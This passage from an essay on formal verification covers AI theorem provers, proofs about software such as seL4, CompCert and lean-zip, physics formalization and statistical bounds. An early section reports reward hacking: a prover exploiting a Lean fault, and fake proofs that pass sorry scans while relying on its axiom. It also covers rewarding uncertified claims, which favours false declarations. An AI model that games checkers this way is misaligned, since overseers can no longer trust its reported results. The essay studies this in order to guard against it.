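DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a specialised prover, substituted dozens of values and left the resulting equations to automatic tactics. A general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the useful structure, f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) − f(0), which shows that f must be linear.

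On ordinary problems without Lean, Kimina-Prover scored lower than the general mathematical model it was built from, both on the MATH benchmark (78.7% against 83.6%) and on the 2024 AIME contest (11.0% against 16.7%). This doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because heavy training on Lean code might have lowered the scores anyway. The comparison also covers only one pair of small models from 2025. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* describes newer systems that rival specialised provers without any additional training.

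A clearer danger is that a model learns to exploit faults in the checking setup. Suppose that on a hard problem a model finds a real proof once in 10,000 attempts, but produces a fake that the setup accepts once in 1,000. Ten of every eleven rewarded attempts are then fakes, and training makes fakes more common. This gets worse as problems get harder.

DeepSeek had already reported that the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of its prover exploited a fault in an older version of Lean. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) found the same behaviour when testing that model on 659 university contest problems. Some of its proofs compiled and passed the usual scan for `sorry`, yet depended on the axiom that `sorry` uses. With 128 attempts per problem, an audit of the axioms removed 8 apparent successes from plain sampling and 19 from a search method. Vamshi and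 Yang don't attribute the difference to the search method. The axiom list exposed every one of these fakes, so the kernel wasn't at fault. AlphaProof's developers ran this kind of check on every proof it found.

Even a perfect checker can't prevent bad training if unchecked claims are also rewarded. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies rewarding a model for declaring a statement derivable, with no certificate required and whether or not the declaration is true. Suppose the honest alternative is to find a counterexample, and the model succeeds 30% of the time. Falsely declaring the statement derivable would always be rewarded, more than three times as often as the honest attempt.

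For tasks that have certificates, the remedy is to reward only certified answers. The paper cites a project that rewards counterexamples only after Lean has verified them. Developers can't do this for tasks without certificates, which are also the tasks where an overseer most depends on the model's honesty.

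## Proofs about software

Of the subjects outside pure mathematics, software is the closest to it. A program has an exact text, so a theorem can cover what the program does on every input. But a proof about a running program has to make assumptions about the machine it runs on. Premise P4 matters here because the overseer's conclusion fails if those assumptions are false.

### Specifying a sorting function

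Suppose an overseer asks an AI for a function that sorts lists of numbers, with a proof that it works. She first needs a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program should do. The obvious one is that the output is in order:

```
(A)  for every list xs:  sort xs is in order
```

A function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies A, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. Requiring the output to contain the same values as the input isn't quite enough, since a function could then turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. Each number has to appear as often in the output as in the input, which makes the output a permutation of the input:

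```
(B)  for every list xs:  sort xs is in order, and
                         sort xs is a permutation of xs
```

*ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) uses these two requirements in a sorting example for people learning proof assistants. Together they determine the output, because a list of numbers has only one ordered arrangement. They don't limit how long the function takes. A function that tries every arrangement until it finds an ordered one satisfies B, but 20 numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements. At a billion per second, trying them all would take 77 years.

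Even with a good specification, a program proved correct can fail on a real machine. In his book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved that a binary search program was correct. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining range, at position (low + high)/2. In 2006 Joshua Bloch of Google reported that the program fails on very long lists, as did the version he had written for Java's standard library. A signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.5 billion and high is 1.6 billion, the sum wraps around to a negative number, and the program looks for an item at a negative position. Bentley's proof holds for mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, but not for the machine's 32-bit integers.

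### Code that arrives with its own proof

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) showed how a computer could safely run code from a stranger. The method is an early example of a certificate from an untrusted producer, and it works like this:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the data it is given.
2. The producer sends machine code together with a proof that the code obeys the policy.
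3. The receiver's own software reads the code and works out a formula that must be true if the code is safe.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof proves this formula. The code can then run at full speed, with no safety checks along the way.

Suppose a program filters network packets of at least 64 bytes and reads byte 12 of each, counting from 0. The formula is that 12 < n for every packet length n ≥ 64. If an attacker changes the code to read byte 80, the receiver's software produces the formula 80 < n, which is false for a 64-byte packet, so no valid proof exists. If the attacker changes it to read byte 20 instead, a proof may pass, but the code is still safe.

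Deriving the formula from the code that arrived establishes premise P3, because a proof about a different program won't match that formula. But a safety policy is much weaker than a full specification, and even a filter that drops every packet would satisfy this policy.

### seL4 and CompCert

By 2009, two projects had proved much more than safety about useful programs, though the proofs took great effort. The first is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. Its developers used Isabelle to prove that its C code behaves as the specification requires. Donaldson (2026), an Imperial College London researcher who spent twelve years on such methods, reports that 8,700 lines of C needed about 165,000 lines of proof. Langley recounts that the team spent about ten times as long on proving as on design and implementation.

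The developers stated that the proof assumed the compiler, the assembly code, and the hardware were correct. In 2013, a follow-up project showed that the compiled machine code matched the C code, which largely removed the need to trust the compiler.

CompCert is a C compiler with a Rocq proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code requires. Of its 42,000 lines, about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the programming languages involved, and 32,000 are the proof.

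In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported testing CompCert and other C compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each random program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in parts that the proof didn't cover, mainly the front end that reads the source code. After its developers fixed these, the researchers found no more wrong code in about six years of processor time.

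One of the CompCert faults was in its formal model of the hardware. The compiler sometimes put a number that was too large for the 16 bits available into a PowerPC instruction. The model didn't include this limit, so the proof could not catch the mistake, but the assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected the instruction.

### How AI has changed the cost

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that verification would never suit real programs, because they keep changing and a changed program may be as hard to verify as a new one. The history of the seL4 kernel gives their argument some support. Donaldson notes that adding one feature to the kernel took about a person-year of new proof work.

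This objection is much weaker if an AI can redo the proof. The best case for comparison is a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich produced the proof at MIT with Claude Code, as they describe in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026).

| | Code | Formal development | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | About 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years |
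| CompCert | About 6,000 lines of compiler | 42,000 lines | About 3 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | About 1.6 million lines | 102 days |

The person-year figures for seL4 come from *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) and those for CompCert from *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Even if both researchers on the xv6 proof worked all 102 days, the proof took less than one person-year. The AI agents needed about ten times as many lines of proof per line of code as the seL4 team, but nobody has to read those lines.

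The projects aren't fully comparable. The xv6 proof doesn't show that one program can't spy on another, which seL4's developers later proved about their kernel. But the xv6 proof covers several processor cores working at once and sudden power failures. It also starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also guided the agents. They designed the overall plan and wrote prompts that added up to about three times the length of their paper.

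The proof uses the official formal model of RISC-V, a public processor design, to represent the processor. Proving the theorem exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V model itself. If nobody had found the bug in the model, every proof that used the faulty part would have been about a slightly different machine.

Their main theorem covers what appears on the screen. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few error messages. A system that never prints also satisfies this theorem, much as the empty list satisfies A. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does print.

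Companies have since applied AI to widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs, produced with the company Theorem, about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed. Claude's proofs are fairly narrow, and a library that gives wrong answers could still pass. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the programs exit normally, without crashes or memory errors, if they start at one of 239 chosen points and receive less than 64 MB of input.

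In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had verified the messaging app Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions (Kohli and Chaudhuri, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, 2026). The proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging rather than the whole Signal library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

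AI also increases the demand for proofs, because people often don't understand the programs that AI agents write for them, as Gavran (2026) points out in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*. Kleppmann (2025) says in *Prediction* that he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have humans review it, and that he would then prefer the proven code to handwritten code. How far such a proof can replace a review depends on what the proof leaves out.

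### Bugs in a program with a proof

Early in 2026 a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean and proved a theorem about the result, called lean-zip:

```
for all data of fewer than 1,073,741,824 bytes, at every compression level:
  decompress (compress data) = data
```

De Moura's slides from March 2026 describe lean-zip as proved correct "for every possible input", though the theorem covers only inputs up to about a gigabyte. The theorem would also hold for a pair of functions that return their input unchanged, so it doesn't show that lean-zip compresses anything. The evidence that it does comes from zlib's test suite, which lean-zip passed, and from further proofs about parts of the compression method.

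The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs. The author removed all the theorems and documentation because the Claude agent doing the testing might give up early if it knew the code had been proved correct. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they did find two faults.

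One bug is in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file states the size of the data inside it, and lean-zip used that size without checking it. A 156-byte file can state a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The program then tries to allocate that much memory and crashes, so anyone who can send such a file to a server running lean-zip can crash the program. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the stated size with the actual file. No theorem about lean-zip covered the archive code.

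The memory fault is in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supplies memory to every running Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n. Like the sum in Bloch's Java program, this sum can overflow, because the runtime's numbers start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and copies in the whole file, overwriting the memory that follows. Attackers often use this kind of error to take over a program. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

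An overseer who took the theorem as a guarantee for all of lean-zip would have made a P2 mistake about the archive code, which the theorem didn't cover. The runtime fault breaks P4, because the proof relied on the runtime carrying out the program as written, and on some inputs it didn't. Still, 105 million attempts found nothing wrong in the verified part, and the Claude agent, which didn't know about the proofs, called it one of the most memory-safe programs it had analysed.

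A similar fault reached users of libcrux, a cryptographic library with formal proofs, when a bug in an unverified lower layer made the library produce wrong results. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, criticised the library's maker for describing this as a problem in the lower layer only, which it called "technically accurate and practically misleading". People who use a library care about its output, not which layer went wrong. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, writes that documentation should state precisely what the proofs cover and assume, and reports that his company has begun revising its own.

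### Checking specifications by testing and review

A proof can fail to expose a requirement missing from the specification. Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, had an AI write a specification for bank transfers. The main theorem was that a transfer of amount f leaves the total unchanged, because one balance changes by −f and another by +f. The AI had left out the requirement that the sender owns the account the money comes from. The proof did not expose this omission, because a theft also leaves the total unchanged. Farchi found it by reading the specification.

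The proof itself also has a gap, because it assumes the two accounts are different, which the specification doesn't require. Suppose a customer transfers 30 from an account holding 100 to the same account, and the program reads both balances before it changes either. It writes 70 and then 130, so the customer gains 30. Farchi's proof is in ordinary mathematical prose, and writing it in a proof assistant would have required dealing with this case.

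Andrews and Zhang (2026) faced the problem on a much larger scale in *Formalizing CPython*. CPython is the program that runs most Python code, and Python has no precise written specification to start from. They had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line and run each copy beside the real Python on at least 50,000 difficult inputs. The agents then proved something about each copy, and a second agent tried to find fault with the result.

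At first many of the proofs were valid but useless. One proof showed only that if the function that counts the numbers in a range returns a number, that number is at least 0. This is also true of a function that always crashes. Fewer than half of the functions checked in one review passed. Andrews and Zhang then told reviewers to ask whether a broken version of the function could pass the same proof. In the file `typeobject.c`, reviewers accepted none of 142 functions in the first round and 135 by the fifth.

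By November 2026 the project had 613,318 lines of Lean and 4,071 accepted functions, about 16% of CPython. It had also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

Some valid theorems were false of the real Python because the Lean copy differed from it in ways the first tests had missed. For example, in the copy of a function that writes JSON data, requests for memory always succeed. Andrews and Zhang therefore also test the accepted theorems against real Python, and withdraw everything that depends on a theorem that fails. Such corrections helped reduce the number of accepted functions in `enum.py` from 35 to 29, before it rose to 37. Testing a theorem on real inputs is a sensible way to check P4, but it can only catch differences that show up on those inputs.

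Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, extended this suspicion to the verification tools. Verus, a verifier for programs in the language Rust, relies on a separate program called a solver. Verus turns the question of whether a program can break its specification into logical formulas, and accepts the program if the solver answers that no values make them true. Such an answer normally comes with nothing to check, and solvers have bugs. Philipp had Claude agents change the solver so that it also produced certificates. A small example uses four conditions on x and y:

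```
1.  x or y             3.  not x, or y
2.  x or not y         4.  not x, or not y
```

The certificate takes two steps. If x were false, condition 1 would make y true and condition 2 would fail, so x must be true. Then condition 3 makes y true, and condition 4 fails. A checker can follow these steps without searching.

The agents wrote all the code and proofs, while a human reviewed the specifications. The resulting checkers, which have their own proofs, certified all 3,726 of the solver's answers for 20 Rust packages. They also accepted 15,662 proofs from a different kind of solver. The Rust packages were the project's own, so this is little evidence of how the method would do on other people's code.

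One specification, which defined the meaning of Verus's internal language, needed six reviews by separate agents and failed four. The writing agents' own checks had passed completely every time. In the fourth review, the reviewer found a specially written symbol that two parts of the system interpreted differently, which led the system to certify a false result. Nearly all the reviewers were copies of the same Claude model as the writing agents, so they may have shared some blind spots. Philipp recommends using a second family of models.

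Philipp also points out a weakness in the specification for one checker that a person has to notice, because no automated check would catch it. The specification requires only that every certificate the checker accepts is valid. A checker that secretly rejects some valid certificates, or one that rejects every certificate, would still meet this requirement.

### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more general objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). His argument was roughly this:

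1. A proof about a program establishes what follows from axioms about an abstract machine.
2. A running program is a physical process, and only observation can show how a physical process behaves.
3. So no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

The article caused an uproar, and ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to condemn it. Others accepted part of the argument. Avra Cohn, who had worked on a proof about a British microprocessor called Viper, agreed in 1989 that a proof can cover only a description of a chip, not the chip itself. The logician Jon Barwise replied that the same is true whenever people apply mathematics. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will stand also relies on a model of the bridge, but the calculation is still useful.

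Fetzer was right that P4 needs evidence from outside the proof, but the proof still provides assurance that testing can't. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many to test. Tests also run on physical machines, so a passed test doesn't guarantee that the machine will behave the same way tomorrow.

A proof also reduces what people have to test. Without proofs, they have to look for mistakes in each program separately, whereas proofs about many programs can rely on a single model of the processor, which everyone who uses it has a reason to test. But an error in a shared model affects all of those proofs at once. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip could change bits in neighbouring rows, an effect now called Rowhammer. Proofs about programs normally assume that memory keeps its contents until the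 program changes them, so the discovery weakened P4 for all of these proofs when the programs run on affected chips.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead state which properties they have proved about which program, and what they trust. For lean-zip, that would mean saying that decompression recovers any data under about a gigabyte if Lean's compiler and runtime and the computer work correctly. Readers could then see that the claim doesn't cover ZIP archives.

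## Proofs in physics and about probabilities

A proof about a program depends on a model of the computer that runs it. As Fetzer objected, only observation can show that the computer matches the model, but engineers designed it to match. Physicists, by contrast, have to find their equations by experiment. A formal proof in physics shows what follows from a model, and measurements are needed to support premise P4, that the model's assumptions are true of the world.

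### A weight on a spring

Suppose a weight of mass m slides back and forth on a spring, and x is its distance from the resting position. If the spring pulls back with a force of −kx, where k measures its stiffness, Newton's second law gives mx″ = −kx. Here x″ is the acceleration, the second derivative of x with respect to time. Writing ω for √(k/m) turns this into

x″ = −ω²x

One solution is x = A cos(ωt). Its first derivative is −Aω sin(ωt) and its second is −Aω² cos(ωt), which equals −ω²x. In Lean the theorem is:

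```
theorem oscillator (A ω t : ℝ) :
  deriv (deriv (fun s => A * Real.cos (ω * s))) t
    = -ω^2 * (A * Real.cos (ω * t))
```

The kernel can check a proof of this for all values of A, ω and t at once, and a proof that the energy of a solution never changes. For a weight of 0.5 kg and a stiffness of 50 newtons per metre, ω is 10 per second, so the weight returns to its starting point every 0.63 seconds.

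The kernel can't check whether a particular spring obeys the equation. Real springs lose energy to friction. If each swing is 1% smaller than the one before, after 100 swings the weight moves about 37% as far as it did at the start, whereas the swings described by A cos(ωt) never shrink. The theorem is still true, but it describes this spring badly. A physicist can add a friction term and prove theorems about the new equation, but she then has to take measurements to find out whether it fits the spring.

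Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, make the same distinction with a theorem about kinetic energy. In Lean, they define a particle as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive. They then define its kinetic energy as ½mv² and prove that this is never negative. Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from the definitions. Physicists have to judge whether the definitions express what they mean, and experiments have to show whether the model fits. At 60% of the speed of light (c), for instance, relativity gives a kinetic energy of 0.25mc², but ½mv² is only 0.18mc². The theorem still holds at that speed, but ½mv² is no longer the particle's kinetic energy.

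Krippendorf and colleagues recommend making each physical assumption a hypothesis of the theorem, so that the theorem applies to any system that satisfies the assumptions. Declaring an assumption as a Lean axiom is riskier. If someone declares in one file that every spring obeys x″ = −ω²x exactly, and in another that some spring loses energy, the two axioms contradict each other and Lean will accept a proof of anything.

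### What physicists have formalized

*HepLean* (2024) describes an early Lean library for high-energy physics. The library grew into PhysLean, which has since merged with a library for quantum information to form Physlib. Physlib's contributors want it to do for physics what Mathlib does for mathematics. It covers some basic electromagnetism and parts of quantum field theory, string theory and quantum information. It isn't meant to derive all of physics from one set of axioms, so a contributor can start from whatever equations a calculation uses.

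Formalization has exposed mistakes in published derivations. One was in a widely cited 2006 paper on the two-Higgs-doublet model, which adds a second set of Higgs fields to the standard theory of particles. The model makes sense only if its energy can't fall without limit, and the paper's condition for this missed a marginal case. A simpler energy formula, ax⁴ + bx³, shows how that can happen. The energy has a lowest value when a is positive and none when a is negative, but requiring a to be at least 0 isn't enough. If a = 0 and b = 1, the energy is x³, which falls without limit as x becomes more negative.

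In quantum information, after people found a gap in the original proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a Lean proof confirmed a corrected argument. Proof assistants can help with errors in derivations like this one, but even a perfect derivation would not show whether nature has a second set of Higgs fields.

### How well AI writes physics proofs

*Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeanPhysBench, a benchmark of 200 physics problems from university textbooks and competition books, all written as Lean statements. It also introduced PhysLib, a supporting library with units and basic laws that is separate from the community's Physlib.

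In one of the easier problems, an object's position after t seconds is 3t² − 2t metres, and the prover must show that the acceleration is 6 m/s² and the starting velocity is −2 m/s. The hypotheses contain all the physics, including the law of motion x = at²/2 + v₀t, so the prover only has to do algebra. Setting t = 1 gives a/2 + v₀ = 1, and t = 2 gives 2a + 2v₀ = 8, so a = 6 and v₀ = −2.

Each model had 16 attempts at each problem:

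| Model | Solved without PhysLib | Solved with PhysLib |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 13.0% |

The library helped the large general models far more than DeepSeek's small specialised prover, probably because the general models were better at using unfamiliar definitions. But on the 34 hardest problems, another small specialised prover, Kimina-Prover, did best with three solved, while Gemini and Claude solved none.

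These scores are from 2025, and current models are much stronger at physics. In 2026 the theoretical physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 research problems with no published solutions, each about a day's work for a leading physicist. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, for less than $3 per correct answer. Its score first appeared to be nearly 90%, but rose after it pointed out subtle errors in the human solutions. The answers did not include formal proofs, so a kernel could not be used to check whether the model or the human solutions were right.

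Newer formal work covers more advanced physics. *AxQM* (2026) is a textbook-scale benchmark of proofs in quantum mechanics, restricted to systems with finite-dimensional state spaces, such as the spin of an electron. Krippendorf and colleagues consider current AI very good at proving theorems that someone has already stated, but weaker at choosing definitions and organising a library. This weakness matters more in physics than in mathematics, because physics papers rarely separate definitions from theorems, and the hardest part is often deciding what to formalize.

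### Units, approximations and limits

In Krippendorf and colleagues' kinetic energy example, mass and velocity are real numbers without units, so nothing stops a user from entering the mass in grams and the velocity in kilometres per hour. Li and colleagues instead gave lengths, times and masses different types. Lean then rejects adding 3 metres to 2 seconds, just as it rejects squaring a word. Checking units catches only some mistakes. For example, a formula that gives kinetic energy as mv², without the ½, has the right units but is wrong by a factor of two.

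Approximations are harder to translate. A pendulum of length L at angle θ obeys θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Textbooks replace sin θ with θ for small swings, which gives the spring equation again. A translator who writes "sin θ = θ for every θ" as a hypothesis has assumed something false, from which any conclusion follows. A usable statement needs a range and an error bound, such as that sin θ and θ differ by at most |θ|³/6. At 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, the difference is below 0.0002. For a pendulum that swings out to 90 degrees, the true period is about 18% longer than the textbook formula gives. Krippendorf and colleagues note that physicists don't usually write such bounds down, and that formalization would require them to.

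Physicists also take limits without specifying the order. A crude model of a magnet with N atoms in a weak field h gives a magnetisation of tanh(Nh), which rises from 0 towards 1 as Nh grows. If N goes to infinity first, the magnetisation is 1 for every positive h and stays at 1 as h goes to 0, but if h goes to 0 first, the magnetisation is 0 for every N. A physicist who writes about "a large magnet in a weak field" usually knows which order she means, but a formal statement must specify it.

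Some assumptions seem too obvious to mention, such as that particles don't jump. Lean sets a function's derivative to 0 wherever the derivative doesn't exist. A particle that sits at x = 0 until noon and then jumps to x = 5 therefore satisfies Lean's version of x″ = 0 at every moment. Newton's first law, that a body with no force on it moves in a straight line at constant speed, would be false for this particle. Adding the hypothesis that x is twice differentiable fixes the problem.

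Physicists and Lean users don't always mean the same thing by "formal proof" either. When Lean users discussed a particle physics paper in the Zulip Chat Archive, one warned that the physicists who wrote it would probably use the term for a proof on paper. Anyone checking the paper's argument in Lean would first have had to build the perturbation theory it used.

### The existence of Yang–Mills theory

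In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954, and versions of it now describe every fundamental force except gravity. The physics blog post *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains that physicists had long used the theory through well-tested approximations and simulations. They lacked a proof that the exact theory behind the approximations satisfies a consistent set of axioms.

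Mathematicians want existence proofs because correct reasoning about something that doesn't exist can lead to false conclusions. Suppose N is the largest positive whole number. Then N² can't be larger than N, so N must be 1. The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion is false because there is no largest positive whole number.

An earlier paper, *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026), gives an easier existence proof. It uses Lean to construct a free quantum field, whose particles pass through one another without interacting. The field is defined in four-dimensional Euclidean spacetime, where time behaves like a fourth direction of space. The paper proves that this field satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms, a standard list of requirements for a quantum field theory. Particles do interact in Yang–Mills theories of the nuclear forces, which makes the mathematics much harder.

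OpenAI gave its proof to a committee of five experts chaired by David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones and the formal proof with the informal treatment. They left the computer to check whether the formal proof was valid, and the hard question was whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced.

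According to a later statement by Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. Such tests matter because a formal theorem can be much weaker than intended. In an extreme case, a theorem stating only that *some* theory satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms would follow from the free field, which has no forces. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

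The result is about pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains gluons, the carriers of the strong nuclear force, but no quarks. Protons and neutrons contain quarks, so the pure theory doesn't fully describe any ordinary matter. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* calls it a subproblem of a larger AI result, which concerns quantum chromodynamics, the theory with quarks included. On November 25 the committee released all of OpenAI's remaining material, marked as unassessed. Existence is also only half of the Millennium Prize problem. The other half, still open in late November, is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, a minimum positive energy for any excitation above empty space.

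Even a complete proof about quarks and gluons would be a theorem about a theory. If experiments at a particle collider showed that the strong force behaves differently from the theory at very short distances, OpenAI's theorem would still be true, but physicists would need another theory. Physicists also had good experimental reasons to use Yang–Mills theory for decades before anyone proved that it exists.

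News reports sometimes miss this distinction. OpenAI's other Millennium result was that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* concluded that, in theory, "the laws of physics themselves" could fail in some situations. But the equations treat water as continuous, while real water consists of molecules. If a calculated speed grows towards infinity, the equations stop describing real water long before the speed becomes infinite.

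### Proof without physical understanding

Physicists were less excited about the Yang–Mills proof than its fame might suggest. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports that the 1,147-page proof passed review, but people saw it as confirming a conclusion physicists already took for granted. 4gravitons expects such a proof to matter mainly in controversial corner cases, where sceptics might not accept the usual approximations.

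A formal version can even make the physics harder to see. Krippendorf and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about formalization, warn that a formal theory may draw attention to loopholes and boundary cases but "conceal the crucial physical meaning". Their warning is more credible because two of the three have a stake in the field. Tooby-Smith started Physlib, and Sarra works for a company that sells formalization tools.

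Scardicchio and Sondhi (2026), in *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport*, tried another way to gain confidence in a difficult proof. Four mathematical physicists had proved on paper that heat doesn't flow normally through certain random chains of quantum spins, because the chains contain rare stretches that block it. The proof shows that a stretch of L spins blocks heat with probability at least e^(−aL), for some constant a. This bound is tiny for large L, but a long chain has many places for such a stretch. If a were 0.1, a chain of a million spins would typically contain a blocking stretch about 138 spins long, since e^(−13.8) is about one in a million.

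Scardicchio and Sondhi carried out the proof's central construction numerically on chains of up to 32 spins. They observed the mechanism, and for the weakest disturbances they tested, the probability of a blocking stretch was one million to ten million times the proved lower bound. The bound is correct but gives almost no idea of the actual probability. Their simulation covers only short chains and proves nothing about long ones, but other physicists can rerun it and see which step is responsible for the result. Scardicchio and Sondhi argue that "human friendly" checks like this will become more important as AI produces more proofs, including formally checked ones.

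### Theorems about probabilities

A proof assistant treats probability as ordinary mathematics. If a die is fair and its rolls are independent, the chance of at least one six in four rolls is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%. The kernel can check this statement about chance with complete certainty, but it can't check whether a real die is fair.

Some theorems need no data because the randomness is part of a defined procedure. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, formalized one from quantum computing. A verifier puts random questions to provers who share entangled particles, to test whether their answers come from a single polynomial of low degree. The theorem is, roughly, that provers who pass with probability close to 1 must be answering almost as if they had such a polynomial. AI agents under human supervision wrote all 126,367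 lines of Lean in 63 days. They corrected side conditions and intermediate error bounds in the published proof and improved the final bound. It is easy to make mistakes when adding up long chains of small errors on paper, so this seems a particularly good use of a proof assistant.

### Three thousand runs without a failure

An overseer who wants to know how often a machine fails has to start from data. Suppose she runs it 3,000 times and it never fails. If every run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^3000. For p = 0.001 this is about 4.97%, and for larger p it is smaller still. Failure rates of 0.001 or more would therefore produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, and statisticians call 0.001 a 95% upper bound on p. (The exact bound is 0.000998.) The arithmetic at the centre of this is a small Lean theorem:

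```
theorem clean_record (p : ℝ) (h₁ : 0.001 ≤ p) (h₂ : p ≤ 1) :
  (1 - p)^3000 < 0.05
```

Suppose she plans to use the machine 100 times. The union bound is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If p is at most 0.001, the chance of any failure in 100 runs is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The rule holds even if the runs influence one another. If they are independent, the chance at p = 0.001 is slightly lower, about 0.095. For 1,000 runs the union bound is 1, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1.

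| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| If the runs are independent and share a rate p, a clean record has probability (1 − p)^3000 | The kernel |
| This is below 0.05 whenever p is at least 0.001 | The kernel |
| The machine ran 3,000 times without failing | The test records |
| The test runs were independent and shared one failure rate | Knowledge of how the tests were run |
| The next 100 runs will each have the same failure rate | Evidence that conditions haven't changed |
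| If each of 100 runs fails with probability at most 0.001, the chance of any failure is at most 0.1 | The kernel |

The assumptions outside the kernel can change the answer greatly. Suppose the machine is a program that always gives the same output for the same input, and the 3,000 runs were really 30 inputs repeated 100 times each. She then has only 30 independent trials, so the upper bound rises from 0.001 to about 0.095. The union bound for 100 runs becomes 9.5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The theorem about 3,000 independent runs is still correct, but it doesn't apply to her runs because they weren't independent.

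The 95% is also easy to misread. It is how often the method gives a correct bound, judged before anyone sees the results, not the probability that this particular machine is safe. Suppose a company tests 1,000 machines, of which 990 fail once in 1,000 runs on average and 10 never fail. About 49 of the 990 will get through 3,000 runs by luck. So most of the roughly 59 machines with a clean record have a failure rate above the supposed upper bound. To say how likely it is that a given machine is safe, the overseer needs to know something about the machines before the test. Some researchers want to require bounds on the risk from AI systems, and those bounds face the same difficulty.

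In Eigner and colleagues' framework, nobody may call a statistical result a proof. Statistical software establishes estimates and tests "for the data and model given", and a person must confirm that these are the data and model the claim is about.

### Guarantees for learning and simulation

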